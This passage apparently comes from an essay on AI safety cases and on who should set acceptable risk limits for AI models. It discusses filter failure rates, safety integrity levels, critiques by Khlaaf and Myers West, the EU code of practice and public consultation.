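In a safety case, the developer states a claim and sets out the argument and evidence for it. The claim might be that the model adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large biological attack. In the earlier example, the unprotected model added 0.5 points. If tests show that a filter stops nine in ten groups, the added risk falls to 0.05 points and the claim holds. If the filter stops seven in ten, the added risk is 0.15 points and the claim fails. Readers can also see that the claim assumes there are only ten groups, which no test of the filter can confirm.

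Ziosi and colleagues report that a few developers have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. Anthropic's framework called for "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's framework also uses safety cases. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the total chance of catastrophe during a model's deployment is below a limit.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies have changed what "safety case" means. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk is acceptable, engineers turn that into a target, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind reversed the last two steps by using the safety case to help set the target. They also complain that when companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale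 catastrophe", the companies do not say what counts as one or how unlikely it has to be, which leaves an evaluator no way to check the claim.

Engineers often state the target as a safety integrity level, which specifies how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it:

| Level | Permitted failures | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
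| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

This scale is hard to use for AI. The 4.4% failure rate of Anthropic's original filter would put it at level 1, the lowest, and the successor's one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts would be better than level 4, but the two tests were too different to compare. The scale also suits equipment that fails at random, such as a valve that sticks. But an attacker who finds a gap in a filter can reuse it and tell others, so the filter's failure rate could change suddenly.

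Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and are less valuable when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A developer can write a convincing case about every danger it has thought of and still miss an important one. This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a weaker reason to do without one, since a company that releases a model without a safety case relies on the same incomplete list of dangers and hasn't written down its argument.

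### Who may judge

Khlaaf and Myers West think the biggest problem is who has been deciding which risks are acceptable. They describe Starr's view that in a democracy an engineer's job ends with calculating the risk, and elected representatives and regulators then decide whether to accept it. They say AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over that decision while governments failed to make it. These groups have justified looser standards by appealing to an arms race with China and to existential risks that Khlaaf and Myers West consider speculative. The two argue that looser standards defeat their own purpose, because if the armed forces adopt unreliable and insecure models to stay ahead, their adversaries will have more weaknesses to exploit.

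Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest for the military uses they focus on. A system that selects targets has a definite job, so officials can set a failure limit for it, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design. The argument is harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for different things. Khlaaf and Myers West would say that this is why nobody should certify such a model as safe in general. They may be right, but somebody still has to decide whether the company can release it.

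Their history is also slightly oversimplified. The NRC set its limits through a long public process, but the nuclear industry proposed its own figures, took part in the workshops and lobbied over the percentage. Starr worked for the electricity industry's research institute when he recommended relying heavily on companies' self-interest. AI differs mainly in that no regulator has yet chosen a number after hearing from the companies.

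Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, though they take catastrophic risks from AI more seriously than Khlaaf and Myers West do. They would let companies choose how to meet the limit, which gives companies a reason to find cheaper and better safeguards. A regulator would have to check the companies' risk estimates and might need to make its own. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to misuse them, so each would have part of the necessary information.

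The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers some rules for deciding what risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it calls for developers to apply risk acceptance criteria and to give their reasons for releasing a model. It also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people circumvent. Developers often leave out this margin. The code also lets them express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". A margin is easy to define for a number, since a company with a limit of 0.1% could aim for 0.01%, but it is unclear how far below "moderate" a risk has to be.

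Outside auditors and evaluators can check a developer's estimate of a risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether that risk is acceptable. METR's researchers inside Anthropic might find that a safeguard stops seven attackers in ten instead of nine. Whether the remaining three are too many is not a technical question for either organization. Starr's rule about engineers also applies to independent experts, including those who design safety ratings.

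Public consultation is the usual way to involve the people who bear the risk, and Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would include members of the public as well as experts. Deciding whom to invite is difficult for AI. The NRC's 1983 policy considered the risk of fatal accidents to people within one mile of a reactor and the risk of cancer to people within 50 miles, and all of them could vote for the government that appointed the NRC's commissioners. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. Even if an American regulator consulted widely, chose a strict limit and enforced it well, most of the people the limit was meant to protect would have had no say in it.
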